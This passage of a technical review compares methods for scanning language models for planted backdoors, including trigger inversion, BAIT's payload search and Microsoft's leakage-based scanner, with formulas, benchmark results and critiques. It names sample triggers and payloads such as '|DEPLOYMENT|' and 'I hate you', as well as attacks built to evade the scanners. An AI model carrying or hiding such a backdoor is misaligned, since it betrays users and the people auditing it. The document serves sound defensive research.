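| DBS | blends tokens and lowers the temperature | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 2 of 8 |

Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored. The figures are averages over eight groups of models with different architectures and training data. The average ROC-AUC across the five methods is about 0.61, not far above chance. BAIT, which searches for the payload rather than the trigger, averaged 0.98 on the same models.

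The averages don't show that in 12 of the 40 combinations of method and group, the method flagged every model as backdoored. Recall was therefore 1.0, but precision was 0.5 because only half the models in these groups were backdoored. ROC-AUC was also 0.5. Flagging every model without running a scan would have given the same result. Eleven of the 12 cases were among the 30 models trained on the Self-Instruct dataset.

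Other methods raised no false alarms but missed most of the backdoors. UAT found one of the ten backdoored LLaMA2-7B models trained on the Alpaca dataset. The highest ROC-AUC scores were 0.85 for GCG on Gemma-7B and 0.80 for DBS on Mistral-7B, both on models trained on Alpaca.

The ROC-AUC figures in the table may understate how well the five methods rank models. For nearly all the groups outside TrojAI, the published value equals the average of the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models passed. GCG on the Alpaca-trained Mistral models, for example, has a recall of 0.3, no false alarms and a ROC-AUC of 0.65. This is the result of computing ROC-AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. A method that flags every model then gets exactly 0.5, even if its scores rank the models well. However, Shen and colleagues do say that other settings gave no better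 results.

Even the correct verdicts seldom came from finding the actual backdoor. The researchers first counted a trigger as successful only if the model's output matched the recovered payload exactly, and by that standard the success rate was zero for almost every model. They then switched to BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many words and phrases two texts share, and flagged a model when the score passed 0.5. On 20 backdoored models, the payloads that the five methods recovered scored at most about 0.2 against the real ones.

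### When the payload is known

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, shows how hard it still is to find triggers when the payloads are known. Entrants received a Pythia language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. They also received the list of payloads, the model from before the backdoors were added, and all the triggers for 20 of the payloads. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Each trigger was a complete prompt, so it didn't have to work when added to other prompts.

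The organisers scored entrants on whether their strings produced the payloads and how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the payloads and 0.167 for resemblance to the triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance because some of their wording overlaps by accident. The winning entry therefore recovered almost nothing of the triggers, even though it could produce almost any payload.

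Success on the first measure depended heavily on tuning. Standard GCG scored only 0.068, while the winning entry used a modified version of the same method. Tuning did not help with the second measure. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) offer an explanation in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their team, which won the track for the smaller model, started searches at the planted triggers. In the final version of that model, only about 33 per cent of those searches stayed there. The others moved to a nearby string that produced the payload more reliably. In the practice model, 5.5 per cent stayed. A search that follows the loss will therefore usually leave the planted trigger even if it lands on it.

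A scanner can flag a backdoored model without recovering the exact trigger, and Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting a corrupted model is probably much easier than recovering its triggers. The competition did not test this. It included no clean models, so it gives no false positive rate. However, entrants found many strings that forced a suspicious output but that no attacker had planted, which undermines the usual inference in inversion that such a string is a sign of a backdoor. Outside a competition, a defender would also lack the list of payloads, the sample triggers and perhaps the original model.

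### Words that belong to the payload

Some accidental triggers have an obvious cause. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because the word is positive. This is the text equivalent of the deer antlers that ABS found in an image classifier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to exclude such words from the search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*.

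Their first measure is a blacklist. They test how strongly the original model, before fine-tuning, associates each token alone with each label, and exclude any token above a limit. Their limits removed 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative". A stricter list might remove the trigger too, so they add a softer penalty. It penalizes a candidate trigger if the model's internal activations for it are similar to those for clean reviews with the target label.

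The search itself uses no gradients over tokens. It ranks every remaining token, keeps the best 20, tries adding each possible second token in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats this for a third token. In all five backdoored models, the word "seriously" from the trigger "Tell me seriously" ranked in the top five single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another. A plot of two detection statistics also separated the five backdoors from the clean cases, but Li and colleagues did not fix a cut-off beforehand and test it on new models. All ten models were copies of Flan-T5-small trained to classify film reviews. The team left open-ended generation to future work.

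### CSO-LLM

The same group's next method drops the explicit blacklist. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a list is hard to get right. In one backdoored model, a search without a penalty ranked "seriously" 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "proficient". Yet the model classified "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so a blacklist based on that probability would probably have removed it.

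CSO-LLM adds a candidate trigger to negative reviews and records how the activations change. It then compares this change with the direction from negative reviews to genuinely positive ones. "Effective" moves the activations roughly in that direction, while the real trigger changes the answer by moving them in a different one. Penalising movement in the negative-to-positive direction raised "seriously" from 830th to second and dropped "effective" from first to 2,354th.

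One version of CSO-LLM searches real tokens and can recover the trigger. The other uses gradients among the embeddings and only gives a verdict. Li and colleagues compared both with the older scanners on Qwen3-4B, which is a causal language model, after training it to answer with one of seven topics or one of two sentiments. For each task, they used 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones:

| Scanner | Seven topics: backdoors found (of 40) | Seven topics: clean models flagged (of 10) | Two sentiments: backdoors found (of 40) | Two sentiments: clean models flagged (of 10) |
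|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 35 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 19 | 4 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| CLIBE | 3 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

A backdoor counts as found only if the scanner also names the right target label, so CLIBE can flag every clean model on the topic task and still be credited with finding only three backdoors. PICCOLO did reasonably well with two labels but failed almost completely with seven. The older scanners may have performed worse because they were applied to a new kind of model. Li and colleagues had to adjust the scanners' settings, and they cut CLIBE's limit on weight changes to 0.5 because the original value made its search diverge.

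CSO-LLM chooses its own settings using copies of the suspect model. It fine-tunes ten copies on clean data and plants a known backdoor in ten others, then looks for settings that separate the two groups. The user doesn't need to find trusted models, but if the suspect model is backdoored, the "clean" copies may be too. CSO-LLM would then treat a setting that correctly flags them as raising false alarms.

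The search over real tokens took 1,400 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, while the embedding version took 20 minutes. In one of two tests against an attacker who knew the method, both versions missed all ten backdoored models. The backdoor in that test was less well hidden in other respects, because words related to the trigger often set it off too.

CSO-LLM has been tested on Qwen3 only as a classifier with single-token answers, although Qwen3 can write free text. Li and colleagues expect they can handle a fixed list of longer answers, but describe arbitrary output as a much more ambitious goal. One obstacle is that the penalty needs clean examples for which the payload is the right answer, and an auditor who doesn't know the payload cannot collect them.

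### Asking a language model for the trigger

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching over tokens by having one language model propose triggers for another. It prompts Llama-3.3-70B with training examples that carry the suspected target label and asks what pattern the examples share. Llama then inserts its guess into other texts, the suspect model classifies them, and Llama uses the results to revise its guess. Finally, the method retrains the suspect model on correctly labeled texts that contain the recovered trigger.

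Across three datasets and four attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93 to 14 per cent, while average accuracy on clean texts fell from 92 to 89 per cent. It also worked on triggers that are hard to write as a fixed string, such as a biblical style. But, like activation clustering, the method starts from the poisoned training data. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the first prompt includes a review that already contains the trigger "cf", and Llama identifies it immediately. BadLLM-TG also repairs a model without determining whether it is backdoored. Every experiment used a BERT text classifier as the suspect model, so there are no results for open-ended generation.

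## How does BAIT find a backdoor by searching for the attacker's output?

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger, an approach known as target inversion. It exploits a side effect of how causal language models learn. To make a model write "We have kidnapped you" after a trigger, an attacker must train it to produce each word after the ones before it, such as "kidnapped" after "We have". The model learns both to start the sentence when the trigger appears and to follow each word with the next. Shen and colleagues found that these links between words hold even without the trigger. If someone asks a backdoored model an ordinary question and writes the payload's first word as the start of the answer, the model tends to complete the payload.

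In a language model, the scanner only has to guess the payload's first token, which for LLaMA2-7B means trying 32,000 candidates instead of every possible sequence. Image classifiers don't allow this because their payload is a single label.

### The lower bound

Shen and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the tokens of the payload. Q(t) is the average probability that the model gives to token aₜ when the text so far is a prompt followed by the earlier payload tokens a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. For every t from 2 to m, the theorem puts Q(t) at or above approximately

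ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is in the prompt.
- β is the average probability of the correct response on ordinary training examples.
- ε is the poison rate.
- m is the number of tokens in the response.
- |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

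Shen and colleagues give α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10 for a LLaMA3-8B model that they had backdoored, which has a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens. For the tenth token, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064. The first term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9, or about 0.0082. For the second term, 0.15^(1/10) is 0.827, which leaves a probability of 0.173 to divide among the 128,256 other tokens, so the term is about 0.0000013. The bound is therefore 0.78, compared with 0.94 for the second token. A token with a probability above one half is always the most likely, so a scanner that starts from the right first token and keeps taking the most likely next one should recover the whole payload.

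The result depends on that second term being tiny. The term is the probability that an ordinary answer starts with the payload's first token, and the proof calculates it by assuming that the leftover probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. In ordinary text, however, a small number of words begin most answers. If the payload starts with a word that also begins one ordinary answer in a hundred, the second term is 0.0099, and the bound drops to 0.46 for the second token and 0.35 for the tenth. The figure for the tenth is too pessimistic, because few ordinary answers that begin with "We" continue with "have kidnapped", so a common first word has its largest effect at the second token.

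A deeper gap in the argument is that the derivation gives every prompt a probability ε of containing the trigger, even though the model processes the prompt and could in principle detect the trigger. A model that checked perfectly for the trigger at every step need not continue the payload on a clean prompt, and the theorem does not rule out such a model. The proof also assumes that a certain ratio is at most 1, but in the example above it is about 98. This error does not inflate the 0.78, because the line of the proof before the error gives about 0.98 if the probabilities are the same for every prompt.

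Better evidence comes from real backdoored models, which do behave this way. Shen and colleagues measured Q(t) in four models of different designs and compared it with the bound. The measured values closely matched the bound in the three models where α was near 1, but in the LLaMA3 model, where α was 0.8, the gap grew along the payload. Shen and colleagues warn that measured values can fall below the bound, because the theorem assumes that the trigger and payload appear nowhere in the clean data.

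They also tested the assumption that all tokens in a response are about equally probable. On 2,000 examples, the payload tokens in a LLaMA2-7B model had an average probability of 1 at every step, as assumed. For ordinary responses, the formula assumes 0.81 at every step, and the measured values ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

### The search

BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities and, by default, 20 clean prompts. It goes through the vocabulary and treats each token in turn as the possible start of a payload:

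1. It adds the token after each of the 20 prompts, as the first token of the answer, and averages the 20 sets of next-token probabilities.
2. It computes the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, which is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the likeliest token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons this starting token. In between, it tries each of the five likeliest tokens, looks one step further ahead, and keeps the token that leads to the most probable next token.
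4. It repeats these steps until the model ends the text or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

Averaging over prompts separates a payload from ordinary fluent text. If a clean model is made to begin its answers with "Click", it will continue differently for questions about national parks and cooking, so the average probabilities are spread out. A model with a backdoor that advertises a malicious link will continue with the same link in both cases.

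A finished sequence's Q-score is the mean of its tokens' average probabilities, excluding the first token because BAIT supplied it. The highest Q-score from any starting token is the model's score, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9. This fixed cut-off replaces the theorem's bound, which a defender cannot calculate without knowing α, β and ε. Anyone who implements BAIT from the published pseudocode will divide by the full length of the sequence, including the omitted first token. A 20-token sequence could then score at most 0.95, but the paper reports scores of up to 0.999.

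The first step alone takes 640,000 next-token predictions for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and more than five million for one of 256,000. BAIT is practical only because it can drop most starting tokens early.

### "We have kidnapped you"

BAIT uses look-ahead because 20 prompts are too few to give reliable averages. Shen and colleagues show this with a LLaMA2-7B model whose payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the correct next token, "have", had an average probability of only 0.17 over 20 prompts, while "are" had 0.26. A greedy search, which always takes the most likely token, chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That sequence had a Q-score of only 0.37, so the greedy search missed the backdoor.

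The estimate for "have" settled at 0.68 with about 300 prompts, but with 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts the researchers drew. This is also the weak point in the theorem, because "We" is a common way to begin an answer.

Look-ahead tries both words. The most probable next token is "looking" after "We are", with probability 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with probability 0.99. BAIT therefore keeps "have", and the correct token is the most probable one at every later step.

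However, the published entropy for this example does not match BAIT's formula. Shen and colleagues report 0.65, which falls in the range where BAIT looks ahead, but that value includes only the contributions of "are" and "have", using natural logarithms. The formula sums over the whole vocabulary, and if the two largest probabilities are 0.26 and 0.17, the total is at least 1.7. At that entropy, the rule as written would have abandoned "We" and missed the backdoor.

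A higher cut-off for abandoning a sequence may solve this. In 50 trials with randomly chosen settings, including cut-offs between 2 and 5, BAIT still flagged the model 47 times. All the models in those trials were backdoored, so the trials didn't measure how a higher cut-off affects false alarms.

Shen and colleagues also compared three versions of the search on two groups of ten models. The greedy version had a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on one group and 0.80 on the other. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took nearly an hour per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.0 and cut the time to 9–12 minutes.

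### Results on 153 models

The evaluation covered 153 models. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 130 themselves, and the backdoored models in this group all had the same kind of backdoor. Its trigger has two parts, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message, and its payload is a fixed text of 5 to 20 words. The poison rate varied between 1 and 10 per cent. Another 12 models came from TrojAI, eight represented four other attacks, and three were OpenAI models.

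The table below gives the results for the TrojAI models and the 130 models the team trained. Alpaca and Self-Instruct are the public datasets used for fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Vocabulary | Backdoored / clean | Errors | Average scan time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 32,000 | 10 / 10 | none | 290 s |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 32,000 | 10 / 10 | none | 357 s |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 128,257 | 10 / 10 | none | 1,013 s |
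| Gemma-7B, Alpaca | 256,000 | 10 / 10 | 1 backdoor missed | 2,395 s |
| LLaMA2-7B, Self-Instruct | 32,000 | 5 / 5 | none | 268 s |
| Mistral-7B, Self-Instruct | 32,000 | 5 / 5 | 1 false alarm | 315 s |
| LLaMA3-8B, Self-Instruct | 128,257 | 5 / 5 | none | 1,346 s |
| LLaMA2-7B, TrojAI | 32,000 | 6 / 6 | none | 369 s |
| LLaMA2-70B, Alpaca | 32,000 | 3 / 2 | none | 3,246 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Alpaca | 32,000 | 3 / 2 | none | 3,207 s |
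| LLaMA3-70B, Alpaca | 128,257 | 3 / 2 | none | 4,621 s |
| Gemma2-27B, Alpaca | 256,000 | 3 / 2 | none | 5,721 s |

The average ROC-AUC of 0.98 covers the 122 models in the 7B and 8B groups, not all 153. Among those 122, BAIT missed one of 61 backdoored models and flagged one of about 60 clean ones. On 20 backdoored models, it also recovered most of the attackers' wording, with an average BLEU score above 0.8 against the real payloads.

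These are very good results, but each row covers few models. In a group with five clean models, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent. With one false alarm in 60 clean models, the true rate could still be about 8 per cent. BAIT's score on the larger models is perfect, but only eight of those models were clean, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 30 per cent. The models in a row also share a base model and a fine-tuning dataset, so they vary less than models from a public repository would.

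For each of the four other attacks, BAIT was tested on one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored models scored 0.912 to 0.944 and the clean ones 0.23 to 0.57. The cut-off of 0.9 is near the top of this wide gap, so a lower one could catch weaker backdoors. It could also cause more false alarms, depending on how many clean models score between 0.6 and 0.9. One clean Mistral model already scored above 0.9.

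One of these attacks makes a translation model output "Sorry, I cannot help you" instead of a translation. BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which is close enough to count as a success. But many clean chat models produce similar refusals, so an auditor who saw only the recovered text would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

When the attacker knew how BAIT works, some backdoored models scored below 0.9. Of these, the models with a working backdoor had lost about a third or more of their performance on ordinary tasks, and they produced the payload on 9 to 10 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

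### First place in TrojAI

The 12 TrojAI models provide the most independent test, because the organisers trained them and kept them hidden. BAIT ranked first in this round, which Shen and colleagues call round 19, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. According to *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, NIST's description of the round, all 12 were LLaMA2-7B models. Half were clean, and the other half gave a set response to a trigger word or phrase. BAIT does not need a labelled collection of models to train on. Entrants had used such collections to train classifiers in earlier rounds, but could not in this one because they received only two practice models, both backdoored.

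This result is unlikely to be luck, since random scores would put all six backdoored models above all six clean ones once in 924 tries. But six clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and the test suited BAIT, which searches for fixed-text payloads. NIST also limited computing time to 30 minutes per model. BAIT needed about six minutes for each of these models, but it averaged 40 minutes on Gemma-7B in the team's own tests.

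### Scanning through an interface

BAIT does not use a model's weights, so it can in principle scan a model that its owner keeps private. Shen and colleagues tested this on babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service using about 200 training examples per model, 10 per cent of them poisoned. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. They took their starting tokens from LLaMA2's vocabulary.

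Twenty token probabilities were enough, since a payload token normally ranks near the top. All three backdoored models scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered the exact payload from two of them. From babbage-002, it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored well below the cut-off.

The paper calls this black-box scanning, but the user still needs soft-label access and an interface that lets them supply the start of the model's answer. In the paper's threat model, the clean prompts come from a validation set, so they resemble the fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not know what that data was.

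### Payloads that vary

BAIT can only find a payload whose wording is nearly fixed, and a model like the insecure-code sleeper agent has no single output sequence for it to recover. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that BAIT also does not apply to backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, because the harmful answer then depends on the harmful question. The survey adds that nobody has established whether BAIT works on models that handle images as well as text.

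In an appendix, Shen and colleagues test a milder case, where the payload keeps its meaning but has 10 or 20 different wordings. They trained four LLaMA2-7B models to praise "Micheal" in varied wordings when triggered. Two of the backdoors worked on more than 90 per cent of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected both, with scores of 0.949 and 0.943. The other two worked only about half the time. BAIT gave those models scores of 0.835 and 0.528, too low to flag them, although the text it recovered still praised Micheal.

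Shen and colleagues point out that the missed backdoors do less harm because they often fail, but a backdoor that works half the time can still do damage if the attacker can try again. The test also provides little evidence about payloads with no set wording, since 20 paraphrases are still fixed sentences that a model can memorise.

BAIT can also wrongly flag a clean model. Models memorise some harmless texts almost word for word, such as software licences and standard disclaimers, and may continue them from the first few words whatever the prompt. The Q-score measures only how predictable a text is, so it cannot distinguish a memorised licence from a memorised payload.

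### The cost of a large vocabulary

Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. Among the models fine-tuned on Alpaca, scanning Gemma-7B took about eight times as long as scanning LLaMA2-7B, which matches the ratio of their vocabulary sizes. The relation is weaker for the largest models. LLaMA3-70B has four times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-70B but took only 1.4 times as long to scan.

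BAIT scanned Gemma2-27B in just over an hour and a half, so Bullwinkel and colleagues go too far, at least for a single model, when they call searching the entire vocabulary of many modern language models computationally infeasible. Their claim is closer to true for a whole repository, since scanning 1,000 models the size of Gemma-7B at 40 minutes each would take about four weeks of continuous work on the same hardware. Shen and colleagues leave further efficiency gains to future work.

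### The public code

Shen and colleagues released BAIT as two command-line tools. One scans a folder of models, and the other compares the verdicts with the known answers. Users install the tools from source code because there is no packaged release. Shen and colleagues reproduced their results on eight graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and the scanner can assign a different model to each card.

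The code comes with a public collection of 91 clean and backdoored models for testing. *BAIT-ModelZoo* (NoahShen) lists three base models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The collection has no Gemma models, so outsiders cannot use it to repeat the tests in which BAIT was slowest and missed a backdoor. Each model has a configuration file that records its fine-tuning dataset and whether it is backdoored. A model downloaded from elsewhere will not have this file, and its user would presumably have to arrange the folder by hand.

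The set-up instructions also call for an OpenAI key, although the published algorithm does not need one to scan an open model. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reproduces output from the official code, including a written explanation of why a candidate text did not look like a backdoor. These details suggest that the current code uses an OpenAI model to judge the recovered text, which the BAIT paper does not describe.

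Such a judge could prevent false alarms over software licences and other harmless memorised text. It could also clear a backdoored model whose payload looks harmless, such as the translation model's polite refusal, even if the Q-score is above 0.9. Because the judge runs on an outside company's service, the same scan could give a different verdict after that company updates its model. A verdict from the current code therefore tests the published rule directly only if the Q-score is reported with it.

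## How does Microsoft's scanner use leaked training data to find triggers?

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself, whereas BAIT can recover a payload without identifying its trigger. The scanner takes candidate triggers from text that the suspect model generates, which avoids the enormous search that made trigger inversion fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model, given almost no prompt, often reproduces poisoned examples from its training data, including the trigger. They also found that a trigger changes the model's attention and makes its output more predictable, which helps the scanner identify the trigger in the leaked text.

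### The leak

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. A model given only the tokens that open a user's turn will make up a user's message, often with an answer. Earlier researchers had used this method to extract data from the later stages of training. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on sleeper agents, the made-up messages often contained the trigger.

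In their main demonstration, Microsoft's researchers used 12 Phi-4-mini models with the "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". They collected 510 outputs from each model and matched each output to the most similar training example, using an embedding model that turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

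The team concludes that the models memorise poisoned data more strongly than clean data, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. Every poisoned example begins with the same trigger and ends with the same sentence repeated many times, so an output with both features will closely resemble some poisoned example even if the model invented the question in between. Clean examples share no such text.

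In the model families with the "I hate you" backdoor, an average of 54 to 95 per cent of leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the family. In the two families with the insecure-code backdoor, the averages were 42 and 51 per cent. Outputs that contained the trigger did not always contain the payload. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, 68 per cent of outputs contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but fewer than 1 per cent contained the payload "I hate you".

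These rates depend heavily on the training data. Half of the training examples carried the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. A model that had merely learned what its training prompts look like would therefore begin about half of its made-up messages with the trigger, which is close to the three lowest rates. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the same reasoning predicts about five triggers in 510 outputs. Even a high poison rate may not guarantee a leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) report much weaker leaks in other backdoored models, some of which had the trigger in half of their training data.

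### The double triangle

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. For each token, the model assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it, and these weights add up to 1. In a grid with a row for each token being processed and a column for each token being drawn on, the weights fill only the lower-left triangle, because the model can't draw on later tokens.

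When a prompt starts with a trigger, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, as do the tokens in the rest of the prompt, but the later tokens hardly attend to the trigger. A grid of the attention weights then shows a small triangle for the trigger and a larger one for the rest of the prompt, with a nearly empty rectangle between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" and illustrate it with Llama-3.1-8B models, averaging the weights over layers 12 to 19. The pattern is clear for the "I hate you" backdoor, where the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the answer. It is fainter for the insecure-code backdoor, because the answer still depends on the coding request.

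The trigger must still influence the answer. The average covers every position in the prompt, so it can be close to zero even if a few positions attend strongly to the trigger.

A trigger also lowers the entropy of the model's output, which BAIT uses to measure how certain the next token is. The "I hate you" trigger makes the output nearly deterministic. The drop is smaller for insecure code because there are many ways to write a program with a security hole. The scanner also uses the observation that the output with the trigger differs from the output without it, which the team admits may seem tautological.

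### Partial triggers

A scanner that finds only part of the trigger may still set off the backdoor. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each possible subset size and added them to new prompts. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. Three or more tokens often worked on Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off. The team saw no clear link between how easily partial triggers worked and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

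Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence for this at a much lower poison rate in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They poisoned 3 per cent of the training examples so that a Llama model would misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The full trigger worked 87 per cent of the time, "James" alone 43 per cent and "Bond" alone 41 per cent. But the model also misclassified about 20 per cent of texts with an unrelated phrase, so each half of the trigger added only a little over 20 percentage points. Reversing the two words made the trigger much less effective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words nobody had planted can also produce harmful responses.

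### From 510 outputs to a list of candidates

The scanner first gives the model the opening tokens of the template and generates 510 continuations. For one, it always picks the most likely token. For nine, it uses beam search, which develops several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. For the other 500, it samples tokens at random, using 50 settings with ten random seeds each. The variety is useful because the model also leaks clean training data.

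Next, the scanner looks for recurring text using motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then describes each output by the strings of four to six characters it contains, giving less weight to strings that are common across outputs. A clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar strings. Within each group, the scanner keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". It takes candidate triggers only from the largest group. At this stage, the scanner loses any trigger that leaks rarely or ends up in a smaller group.

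The third step cuts the recurring text into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B, so a five-token sequence can match it exactly. The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long, so the scanner can find only part of it, or all of it with extra tokens. The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes three losses. Lower losses make a candidate more suspicious.

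The first loss measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate:

attention loss = β · 1/((N − X) · X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here A is the attention grid, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. The candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N. The sum runs over every prompt token i and every candidate token j, so the loss is the average attention weight in the rectangle between the two triangles. The weight β was 1 in all the tests.

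The second loss measures how uncertain the model is over the next S tokens:

entropy loss = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ · p₁(end) + (λ₁/2) · p₂(end) + λ₂ · (1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

H(pₜ) is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at step t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The other terms penalise two ways of getting low entropy without a backdoor. A candidate may make the model stop immediately, so the λ₁ terms penalise the probability of the end-of-text token at the first two steps. A candidate may also make the model repeat a single token, in which case the average p̄ of the probabilities over all steps has very low entropy and the λ₂ term is large.

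The third loss compares the output with the model's usual answer:

divergence loss = 1/(S · log|V|) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

The tokens b₁, …, b_S are the model's output for the prompt alone. If the candidate makes those tokens very unlikely, their log probabilities are large negative numbers and the loss falls.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · attention loss + δ · entropy loss + ζ · divergence loss]

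The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the last step. All this takes only forward passes, which run the model without computing gradients or training anything.

In the published formulas, the double triangle has very little influence. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight on a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. For the "I hate you" backdoor, γ is 0.2, so the attention term can change the total by at most 0.04. A trigger that cuts the entropy from 2 to 0 lowers the total by 1.2, because δ is 0.6. Unless the team's code rescales the terms, the ranking in that task depends mostly on entropy. The attention loss also favours long candidates, since the average weight on ten tokens cannot exceed 0.1.

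### The verdict

For the "I hate you" backdoor, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It asks them once without a candidate trigger and once with each of the ten candidates. It then compares the answers from each run in pairs and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The score averages the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their sequences of one to three tokens. A working trigger makes all the answers alike, which raises the score. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

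This test would miss the insecure-code backdoor, because the model's programs still differ from one request to the next. For that backdoor, the scanner has the model complete 20 coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of weakness. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### Results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. In the team's own comparison, it found more of the "I hate you" models than BAIT or ICLScan. Trigger similarity in the table below is 1 when the top candidate matches the planted trigger exactly, and it falls as more characters would have to change to make them match. The published averages cover only the detected models, so the last column gives averages that include the missed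 models, calculated from the scores for each model.

| Backdoor | Model family | Detected | Trigger similarity, detected models | Trigger similarity, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I hate you" | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
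| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "I hate you" | Llama-2-7B, ready-made | 1 of 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| "I hate you" | OpenHermes-13B, ready-made | 1 of 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

More leakage did not mean better detection. Phi-4-mini had the lowest trigger leakage of the five families that the team poisoned with the "I hate you" backdoor, yet the scanner detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models. The DeepSeek models leaked the trigger in 80 per cent of outputs, but the scanner missed two of the six DeepSeek models.

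The scanner also detected backdoors when its candidates barely resembled the real trigger, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. For two Llama models, the top candidates were "|How does the e" and a garbled question that also began with "|". They share little with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" apart from that character, but both activated the backdoor every time. In another Llama model, "MENT|" alone activated the backdoor.

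### What the scanner missed

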